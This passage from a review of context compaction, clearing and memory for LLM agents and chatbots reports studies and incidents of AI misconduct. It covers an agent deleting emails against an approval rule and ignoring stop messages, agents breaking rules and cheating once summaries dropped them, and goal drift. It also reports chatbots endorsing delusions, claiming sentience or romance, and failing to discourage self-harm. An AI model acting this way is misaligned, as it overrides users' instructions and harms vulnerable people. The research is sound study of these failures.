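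Wan and colleagues also tried to remove the inertia through training. At each step of a game, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the last six rounds. The environment carries out the full-history action, which is probably the worse one, and the run continues from there. If the two actions differ and at least 20 steps have passed, they become a training pair, with the short-context action $a^s$ labeled as better than the long-context action $a^l$. The method does not check these labels, so it needs no rewards or expert examples.

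Training uses DPO, with the short context $C$ as the input for both actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^s \mid C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^s \mid C)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid C)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from $a^l$ to $a^s$. The context $C$ comes from a run in which the model chose its actions from the full history, so it often contains the loops the model should learn to leave. The method resembles on-policy training in this respect, although the pairs stay fixed once collected.

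Training on 8,000 pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with its full history. The trained model with its full history still scored about ten points lower than the untrained model with clearing. For this model, deleting old rounds helped much more than training it to resist them, and doing both worked best.

Llama gained only 0.6 points with clearing and lost 0.4 with its full history. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama had less inertia to remove. In the crafting game, the untrained Llama repeated its last action 6% of the time, compared with 28% for Qwen3-8B. Their explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. The training and the agent tests used the same eight environments, so it isn't clear how well the gains would carry over to new ones.

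### Whether summaries help only by clearing

Wan and colleagues conclude that summarizing helps mainly because it clears the history, and that the text of the summary matters much less. Their table tests this directly by comparing clearing alone with clearing plus a summary. Adding the summary lowered the average by 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Llama and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

That supports the claim for these games on average, but in ALFWorld the summary beat plain clearing for all three models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points. The small models that played the games also wrote the summaries, and a stronger summarizer might have written more useful ones.

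On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the effect of adding a summary depended on whether the agent could still read recent rounds. With the six most recent rounds kept, clearing alone scored 29.3 and clearing with a summary scored 28.1, a difference well within the margin of error. With no rounds kept, the summary raised the score slightly, from 25.0 to 27.7, but made the agent overconfident. The agent answered before reaching the step limit in 63.7% of cases, up from 29.3% without the summary, and the accuracy of those early answers fell from 56.0% to 37.4%.

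The AppWorld results contradict the claim more clearly. Min and Chen's agent solved 76.8% of tasks with summaries, compared with 53.2% when the application dropped the oldest turns. This is closer to a window than to periodic clearing, but a gap of over 23 points is hard to explain unless the content of the summaries mattered. The agent did better still with the full history, which suggests that inertia did little damage to this newer model in runs of about a dozen steps.

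*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures what a summary preserves by sampling an agent's next action 24 times under different versions of its context. The distance from the agent's behaviour with the full history was 0.149 with an old summary plus the raw events since then, 0.233 with a new summary that also covered those events, and 0.289 when those events were missing. By this measure, the new summary kept about 40% of the recent events' influence. Whether a larger distance is worse depends on the history, since acting differently is an improvement if the full history has led the agent into a loop.

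### Hiding tool output instead of summarizing

In software work, most of an agent's context is text the model didn't write. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of an average turn. They compared summaries with masking, a simpler method that replaces tool output older than ten turns with a short placeholder and keeps all of the model's reasoning and actions. They tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

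| Problems solved (%) | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Masking and summarizing each roughly halved the cost in most setups. Only the losses for Gemini with reasoning were statistically significant. Masking was usually slightly cheaper than summarizing, partly because agents took more turns with summaries. Gemini without reasoning, for example, averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop.

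Masking leaves the model's earlier turns intact, whereas a summary replaces most of them. If those turns were seriously hurting performance, summaries should have outperformed masking, and they didn't. This is only indirect evidence against self-conditioning in software work, because a summary also loses useful details, which could cancel out any benefit of removing the old turns.

Masking also needs tuning. In a different agent program, OpenHands, a ten-turn window made performance much worse, and the researchers had to widen it to 58 turns. They suggest that ten turns contain less useful information in OpenHands because it keeps failed attempts in the history. On 50 problems, a hybrid that masks first and summarizes only once a run has become long cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

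### Agents that learn to write their own summaries

Developers can also train a model to write summaries that it can use. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to do the task and write summaries together. After this training, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The original model, also using compaction, scored 6.6 and 4.9 points lower. The gains may come from better coding, better summaries or both. Separating these effects would require giving the trained model's summaries to the untrained one.

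ReSum, an earlier system, fine-tunes a separate model to write the summaries and uses reinforcement learning to teach the agent to continue from them, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). MEM1 learns to manage a changing memory on question-answering and web tasks, but Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that its developers did not compare it with simply omitting old text, and that its runs were only hundreds of tokens long.

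It is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which summaries helped, just as it is with the replies in a conversation. This problem is the motivation for *RECAP* (2026), a training method unrelated to the recap control of Laban and colleagues. SFT on example summaries avoids the problem, but it teaches a model what summaries look like more reliably than how to write ones that serve their purpose. In one case from *AutoCompact* (2026), the SFT model's summary recorded an unresolved syntax error and then proposed finishing the task. The summary from the version trained with reinforcement learning proposed checking the finished changes, which fitted the state it described.

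*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that waiting to summarize until the context is nearly full leaves old errors in it for many steps, while summarizing on a fixed schedule may interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask and erase information it still needs.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

A summary can cause an agent to make mistakes by leaving out information it needs. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without permission. The summary of the conversation left out that condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

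Repeated summaries make this worse. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which proposes a rival memory system, planted 20 project decisions in a conversation. After one round of compaction 91% of them survived, after two 62%, and after three 46%. If each round had lost 9% of the remaining decisions, as the first did, about 75% would have survived all three.

Summaries can drop an agent's instructions without lowering its score on ordinary benchmarks. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent that forgets its progress can usually reread its own files, but it can't recover the rules it was given that way because they aren't in any file. One task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them and the tenth omitted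 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. However, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows more directly that losing a rule changes behaviour. Seven models received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one deliberately tight summary, they broke it in 30% of cases. In a check of 81 of these episodes, models broke the rule 0% of the time when the summary had kept it and 40% of the time when it hadn't.

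Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 cases per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The summarizer drives the failure, as Chen concludes, but the agent also matters, although Chen concludes otherwise. After reading DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude. When the application copied the rule word for word into the context after every compaction, violations fell to zero for all seven models. This added about 47 tokens, and it works only for rules that someone can quote.

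In these cases the agent forgets a rule the user gave it, which is a different problem from being misled by its own earlier outputs. Compaction causes this forgetting, and developers have to weigh that against any drift it removes.

### Guesses that become facts

A summary can also turn the model's guesses into apparent facts, as when one attributed the assumed driving speed in the Elvis problem to the user. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes why the agent can't easily tell. With $m$ for the summary, $h$ for a history that could have produced it and $s$ for the true state of the task, the best the agent can do is

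$$P(s \mid m) = \sum_h P(h \mid m)\,P(s \mid h)$$

The Elvis summary would read the same if the user really had given the speed, so the agent can't tell whether the user did, however carefully it reasons.

Wan and colleagues examined 15 failed BrowseComp runs and found that two thirds of the summaries presented uncertain information in definite language. One summary gave *Savannah* as the television series matching the question, then described one of the required facts about the cast as unconfirmed.

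Min and Chen checked 26,881 summary entries against the tool output and the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, lacked a source, but 67.7% of open to-do items did. Their automatic judge tends to be strict, so these percentages are upper limits. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the whole list, and the agent sent titles the friend hadn't asked for.

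Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the action that made the run fail carried out a specific summary entry, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by the tool output. This is limited evidence of harm, because they traced only failures, and an agent that works from a summary also carries out its entries when it succeeds. But they also tested a remedy that deletes entries without a source. It raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9%, which suggests that the unsupported entries do some harm.

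Only 20.5% of the unsupported plans and decisions in one summary reappeared in the next, yet each new summary contained about four of them. This suggests that the summarizer mostly makes new mistakes at each compaction instead of carrying over old ones.

### Taking over a drifted run

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents inherit drift from full transcripts. The agents managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximize profit, while receiving messages that urged them to favour low-emission companies. Drift was scored from 0, with all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that didn't. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed essentially no drift.

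The newer models then took over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with reasoning usually recognized the right goal but pursued it poorly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. The researchers count keeping those stocks as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it may partly reflect a tendency not to reverse earlier trades.

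In another test, the researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal and let it continue from its own history. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude switched much more reliably with reasoning. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's own past conduct can override its assigned goal, although the holdings and earlier messages also stayed in place and may have contributed.

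*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in the same simulation and attributes drift more to pattern-matching than to distance from the instructions. The model drifted less after a long block of one repeated token than after a history that kept the real user messages but replaced the model's replies with random sentences. But the random sentences contained no drifted decisions to copy, so the comparison doesn't show what the model's own decisions contributed.

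### When a drifted model writes the summary

No study appears to have tested the case that matters most for compaction, in which a model drifts, summarizes its own run and continues from the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacts only runs that went on to succeed, so it measures how much compaction disrupts runs that were going well. Researchers could start with Menon and colleagues' drifted transcripts, have the drifted model and a fresh model each write a summary of them, and compare how a third model behaves when continuing from each summary, with and without the original instructions.

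Until someone does this, the related results suggest trusting some parts of the summary more than others. Names, numbers and tool results are fairly safe, because an application can check them against the record. The drifted model's plans, its account of what the user wants and its judgement of its own progress are most likely to carry the drift. The application can instead take the goal and the rules from the user's original words. It can also leave a few recent rounds in place, which kept the BrowseComp agent from answering too early.

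Checking sources can also miss errors. Min and Chen's judge accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false claim that gets through once will look supported at every later compaction.

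## Evidence from logs of real conversations

Huang and colleagues used logs of real conversations, which change subject in ways SHARDED conversations don't, to study how much of the history a chatbot needs. They measured the quality of replies to ordinary requests. Other studies, using logs from people who reported psychological harm, measure something closer to character, such as whether the chatbot endorses delusions.

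### Replies to real users with less history

Huang and colleagues took 200 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools conversations with several chatbots. Each conversation had 5 to 10 rounds. From the second round onward, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 answered the user's recorded messages, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history reply with the full-history one. The table shows how many of the four models did comparably well with less history.

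| What the model reads before the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for "comparable" allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two confidence intervals, so the table rules out large losses but not small ones.

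Summaries worked best, often beating the full history while using about an eighth of the context. They also shortened the typical reply by about 25%. In one conversation, a user who already had a function for splitting text asked for a different one to use in testing. The model mostly rewrote its first function when given the full history, but when given summaries it wrote the one the user wanted, in a quarter of the length.

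Brevity may also have helped because Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens per reply, including its reasoning. The judge criticized some of its replies for stopping mid-sentence, and a context that leads to shorter replies makes such cutoffs less likely.

Real conversations tolerate this much deletion partly because many messages don't depend on earlier ones. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained requests. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java", which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without saying what to change, and these are the hardest to answer without the earlier reply.

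In the main test, the models read histories containing the logged chatbot's replies, not their own. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model read its own replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill and GPT-OSS-20B then did better with no replies than with all of them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history. The first two models' results might reflect self-conditioning, but their own replies may also have been less useful to keep because they were worse than the logged ones, which came from stronger chatbots. The second version did not test summaries, which gave the study's best result, so that result comes only from histories that other models wrote.

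### How often errors carry over

To estimate how common context pollution is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) in 59 conversations (39.3%). The table gives the published counts by type, which add up to 103, and examples from several models.

| What carries over | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old intent | 39 | A user moves a story to a new place, and the model confuses it with the old one. |
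| Code | 30 | A user corrects some chart code. The model fixes the function names but still imports from packages that don't exist. |
| False facts | 27 | The model lists *The Bell Jar* as a novel with a child narrator, then repeats this in an abstract. |
| Reasoning habits | 6 | A trace lists about 30 items beginning with "Also". Two turns later, another lists more than 50. |
| Formulas | 1 | The model writes a formula with the temperature setting upside down, then uses it to explain temperature backwards. |

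The researchers confirmed some of the flagged replies by hand, which guards against false alarms but not against missed cases.

In one WildChat conversation, GPT-4 wrote a program that should have kept a population of 10 individuals. Its successive repairs, each a patch on the previous version, produced populations of 2, then 8, then 2 again. The user gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new chat, which is the remedy Laban and colleagues recommend.

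Huang and colleagues then tested whether length alone could explain the carry-over. They replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of equal length, from Wikipedia or, for code problems, from random programs. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 cases, which covered the three most common types. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier "unrelated garbage text".

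The test was almost certain to succeed, because a model can't repeat a false claim about *The Bell Jar* if the claim is no longer in its context. The result confirms that the content of the replies matters, but it doesn't show that the new answers were good.

The researchers returned to the SHARDED mathematics problems, which have definite right answers, and found that deleting the model's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one problem, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree. Qwen3-4B assumed that the trunk was 10 inches wide and kept working with its volume, reaching $97.80 instead of $96. Without its earlier replies, it divided up the length and got the right answer.

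### A filter that chooses when to keep replies

If old replies help on some turns and harm on others, an application could decide at each turn whether to include them. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict when the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's full-history answer. Its inputs include the round number, the length of the history, the type of request and numerical representations of the text.

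The filter then subtracts a penalty for length. If $\hat{P}_i$ is the predicted probability that the full history wins at turn $i$, $l_i$ the number of tokens in the earlier replies and $\bar{l}$ the average of that number, the score is

$$\hat{S}_i = \hat{P}_i - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar{l}}$$

The application keeps all the replies if the score is at least $\tau$ and drops them all otherwise. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, $\tau$ is 0.3 and the predicted probability is 0.45. The application then keeps a history of half the average length, which scores 0.40, but drops one of twice the average length, which scores 0.25.

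The filter kept over 99% of full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. That reduction is small, given that more than a third of messages stand alone. One reason is that the filter can't keep one useful reply without keeping all the others. The classifier is also weak. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.61 out of 1, and no single input was a statistically significant predictor. Turn Surgery had a similar problem.

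More aggressive filtering saved more tokens, cutting them by 38 to 49% across all four models, and the resulting answers matched or beat those given with the full history on 88 to 93% of turns. But turns where the filter kept the full history presumably count as matches automatically, so the losses must fall on the turns where it dropped earlier replies.

### Keeping the beginning and end of each reply

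In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to detect when a user's new request conflicts with an earlier one. In their example, someone planning a family trip with children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The 300 test dialogues, built from WildChat and two other collections of logs, average about three turns.

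The table gives F1 scores on a 100-point scale.

| Earlier replies | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Beginning and end kept | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Kept in full | 79.0 | 78.4 |

Trimming replies did best both times, though its lead over full replies after SFT is within the margin of error. The researchers used trimmed replies throughout the study, so their other design choices may suit that format. The test also measures how well a model classifies requests, not the quality of its replies. Still, the result is consistent with the success of one-sentence summaries. A model seems to benefit from knowing roughly what it said, without needing most of the text.

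### Logs of delusional conversations

Huang and colleagues' sample would probably miss most persona drift. They selected conversations by keywords such as "algorithm", "budget" and "essay" and removed toxic ones. Such keywords favour coding and writing, where Lu and colleagues found little drift. The judge also scored one reply at a time, so it could miss a small change of tone that built up over many turns.

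Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm. Where the model was known, most messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. An AI annotator found that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who talk for longer might be more likely to send or receive them.

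Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used these logs to estimate how far each side's delusional messages predict later ones. In their statistical model, each such message raises the log-odds that the chatbot will endorse a delusion, and the effect fades with every reply. After $k$ chatbot turns, the remaining effect is

$$\beta \cdot 2^{-k/h}$$

where $\beta$ is the initial strength and $h$ the half-life in turns. For a user's message, $\beta$ is 5.68 and $h$ is 0.46. For one of the chatbot's own messages, they are 1.25 and 2.52.

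| Chatbot turns since the message | Effect of a user's message | Effect of the chatbot's own message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The user has the stronger immediate effect, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message matters most. But the chatbot's influence on itself lasts longer and accumulates. On average, it raised the log-odds of another delusional message by 1.09, roughly tripling the odds. Each of the other paths, including the chatbot's effect on the user, averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. Part of the difference arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users.

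This is the most direct evidence from real conversations that self-conditioning affects more than accuracy, but it is correlational. A chatbot's messages will resemble one another if the conversation stays on one delusional subject for an hour, even if none of them causes the next. Mehta and colleagues call self-consistency a "double-edged sword" and recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply.

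### Newer models in the same conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users' logs to newer models. Each excerpt had up to 20 messages and came from a point where the original chatbot had behaved in one of 16 ways, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The new model answered each of the user's messages, but the user's next message always came from the original transcript.

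In the excerpts chosen for delusional behaviour, that behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, so its large drop probably comes mainly from the selection of bad excerpts and differences in setup. GPT-4o's new rate is therefore the fairer baseline for GPT-5.4, whose rate was still much lower. A model can evidently resist much of the influence of a delusional history, at least when another chatbot wrote it. GPT-5.4's rate was only 2.6 points lower at its high reasoning setting, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

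Longer histories made GPT-5.4 worse. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before an excerpt, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. To find out whether earlier bad replies explained such changes, they fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the behaviour appears in the new reply and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of earlier replies that show the same behaviour. With $p$ held constant, 100 more messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of claims of a relationship with the user by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

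So deleting only the replies that show a harmful behaviour probably wouldn't undo all the damage of a long conversation. But length alone doesn't explain the remaining effect, because the added messages also contain the user's own delusional statements and the chatbot's general tone, neither of which $p$ captures.

Neither replay study tested whether context management helps in these conversations. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-5.4 the same excerpts with the chatbot's replies removed or summarized. Summaries might work less well here than they did for ordinary requests, because a summary such as "The assistant told the user that it loved her" would leave out nearly all of the old reply's text but keep the part most likely to sustain the drift.

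## What deployed products do, and what the remedies cost

Companies that sell chatbots and agents routinely summarize, clear and restart long conversations. Their documentation explains how these features work and what they cost, but includes almost no measurements of accuracy or character. Two of the three real cases below concern a chatbot's conduct, and the third concerns an agent that broke an instruction.

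### Compaction, clearing and memory files

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for compaction: a long conversation would otherwise outgrow the context window, and reply quality falls as a conversation grows. A developer can keep the latest turns word for word, or replace the summarizing prompt if the standard one drops something important. For agents that process a queue of customer tickets, Anthropic suggests compacting after every few tickets so that compaction doesn't interrupt one halfway through.

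Anthropic's *Context editing* includes the default prompt for a version of compaction that runs in the developer's own program. Under this prompt, the summary should include the user's request and constraints, the progress so far, approaches that failed, next steps and any promises made to the user. This should preserve some of the rules that agents lost in the compaction experiments. But the prompt has no instruction to separate what the user said from what Claude assumed, so a guess like the driving speed in the Elvis problem could still appear in the summary as a fact. Anthropic also warns that this kind of compaction is a poor fit for tasks that need exact recall of early details.

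A simpler feature clears old tool results, such as the contents of files. By default, it starts once the input passes 100,000 tokens, keeps the three latest results and replaces older ones with placeholders. Anthropic says irrelevant content weakens the model's focus, so the feature is partly meant to improve output quality. But it leaves the model's own replies in place and therefore does little to reduce self-conditioning.

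Before clearing begins, Claude can receive an automatic warning to save what it needs in memory files, which it can read later. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can give a similar warning before compaction. Memory files protect information from deletion, but the model writes them, so they can also preserve its wrong conclusions.

OpenAI offers compaction to balance quality, cost and speed. Its servers return an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and that people aren't meant to read. Automatic compaction preserves any tools and settings the developer changed during the conversation, but a developer who triggers compaction by hand has to restate those changes afterwards. Restating them resembles the remedy that worked in *Governance Decay*, copying a rule back into the context, but it covers only tools and settings, not what the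 user asked for.

Huang and colleagues note that coding products also let users clear or compact a conversation by hand, and they quote a user who recommends starting over after three to five replies. Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, advises users to clear the conversation if they have corrected Claude more than twice on the same problem, because by then the context is full of failed attempts. Of these measures, only Anthropic's advice is clearly aimed at drift. Developers built the others mainly to limit length and price, and the loss of quality they mention could come from length alone.

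### Whether products keep old reasoning

Developers used to remove a model's old reasoning traces between turns, but many now keep them.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep only the current turn's reasoning | Keep all of it, from Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 onward |
| OpenAI | Leave out earlier turns' reasoning | Keep it by default since GPT-5.6 |
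| DeepSeek | Return an error if an application sends it back | Ignore it in plain chat, require it in requests with tools |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Thinking* and the second from OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models. The older DeepSeek rule is in DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model* and the newer one is in its *Thinking Mode*. Kimi K3 always keeps its reasoning, according to Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models*.

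Products that keep old reasoning do so because it lets an agent carry on from where it stopped, and because an unchanged transcript makes better use of the cache, which lowers the price. Anthropic states that keeping old reasoning does not harm performance, and this may well be true of models trained to work that way. But nobody has repeated the running-sum test, in which reasoning models resisted their own errors, on a current product that keeps its old reasoning.

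Keeping the reasoning has also made it harder to edit the rest of the history. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some people were altering earlier messages to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, then training rival models on it, which is a form of unauthorized distillation unrelated to drift. On Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a request fails if the application has changed anything that came before a piece of reasoning. The developer can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic says this can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes. On several slightly older models, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

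An application that rewrites old replies or replaces them with "Acknowledged." would break this rule. Anthropic's own clearing and compaction features still work. OpenAI has a milder rule from GPT-6.2 onward. Inserting or rewriting text removes the reasoning that follows it, but deleting a whole item does not by itself do so. Losing this reasoning may not matter much to a developer who wants to remove drift, since the reasoning behind a bad reply probably contains the same bad assumption. It matters more for an agent halfway through a task.

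### Three cases from real use

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group in February 2023. Users soon published long conversations in which the chatbot declared its love for a journalist and argued with people who corrected it. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone its designers had not intended. On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, after which the user had to clear the context and begin a new topic. The company relaxed the cap within days.

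The cap is the crudest form of restart rule, and it must have prevented some of these conversations, because a five-turn session can't reach fifteen turns. But it doesn't show what caused them, because it limits the length of the context, the user's provocations and the chatbot's own replies all at once, and Microsoft itself said that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. The cap also prevented all long conversations, including harmless ones.

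OpenAI described a similar problem in an August 2025 statement, *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The following month, OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October, it estimated that its updated models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

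A company has little reason to exaggerate a failure like this, so the statement is good evidence that the problem was real. But it gives no failure rates for conversations of different lengths, and it doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's earlier replies from that of the user's messages. OpenAI's main technical changes were to the model rather than the history it reads, so they can't show whether a shorter or cleaner history would have helped.

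The third case comes from Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026, Yue connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to an email inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but not to act without approval. The setup had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. Messages Yue sent from a phone did not stop it, so Yue ran to the computer to shut it down.

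This case shows that losing an instruction can do harm outside a laboratory. It can't show how often that happens, and the diagnosis is Yue's own. A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop, because those messages arrived after the compaction. The controlled experiments on lost rules are better evidence of cause.

### The cost of fifty turns

Suppose a conversation has 50 turns, and each adds 500 tokens to the context. If the application resends the whole conversation every turn, the model processes 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second and 25,000 on the last, for a total of 637,500. If it sends only a window of the six latest turns, the model processes at most 3,000 tokens per turn and 142,500 in total.

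With caching, the full history becomes cheaper than the window. Suppose that new tokens cost the full price and cached tokens cost a tenth of it. Only 25,000 of the full history's 637,500 tokens are new, so the whole conversation costs as much as 25,000 + 61,250 = 86,250 ordinary input tokens. The window still costs 142,500. Each token's stored computation depends on every token before it, so when the window drops its oldest turn, the provider has to recompute all the remaining turns.

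Periodic clearing avoids most of this recomputation. The model reads 142,500 tokens over 50 turns on Wan and colleagues' schedule, the same number as with the window. But the beginning of the context stays the same between clearings, so 117,500 of those tokens can come from the cache, and the cost falls to the equivalent of 36,750 full-price tokens. In Wan and colleagues' speed tests, models processed input two to seven times faster with clearing than with a window.

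Real prices differ from this sum in two ways. Storing tokens in the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, both in Anthropic's *Pricing* as of October 2026 and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Reading them back costs a tenth with GPT-6 Astra and most Claude models, but only a twentieth with Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth with Claude Fable 5.1. With $N$ turns of $m$ tokens, a storage price of $w$ and a reading price of $r$, the full history costs

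$$C = wmN + rm\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

The table gives the results for 50 turns, in ordinary input tokens.

| | Tokens read | Simple sum | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 637,500 | 86,250 | 92,500 | 61,875 | 46,563 |
| Six-turn window | 142,500 | 142,500 | 142,500 | 142,500 | 142,500 |
| Periodic clearing | 142,500 | 36,750 | 43,000 | 37,125 | 34,188 |

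At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, the full history costs $0.93, the window $1.43 and clearing $0.43. With the full history, each turn costs more than the last, so the window becomes cheaper overall after about 92 turns at these prices and about 187 with Opus 5.5.

The sum is for a cache that never expires. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes, which suits an agent that acts every few seconds better than a person who takes long breaks between messages. If the cache expired during every pause, the full history would cost at least 637,500, and the window and clearing would cost 142,500 each. The sum also leaves out the system prompt, which can stay in the cache under all three methods, and includes no caching for the window, although the window could use the cache during the first six turns.

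### When clearing and summarizing pay off

Each clearing adds overhead because the provider must store the remaining context again, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear.

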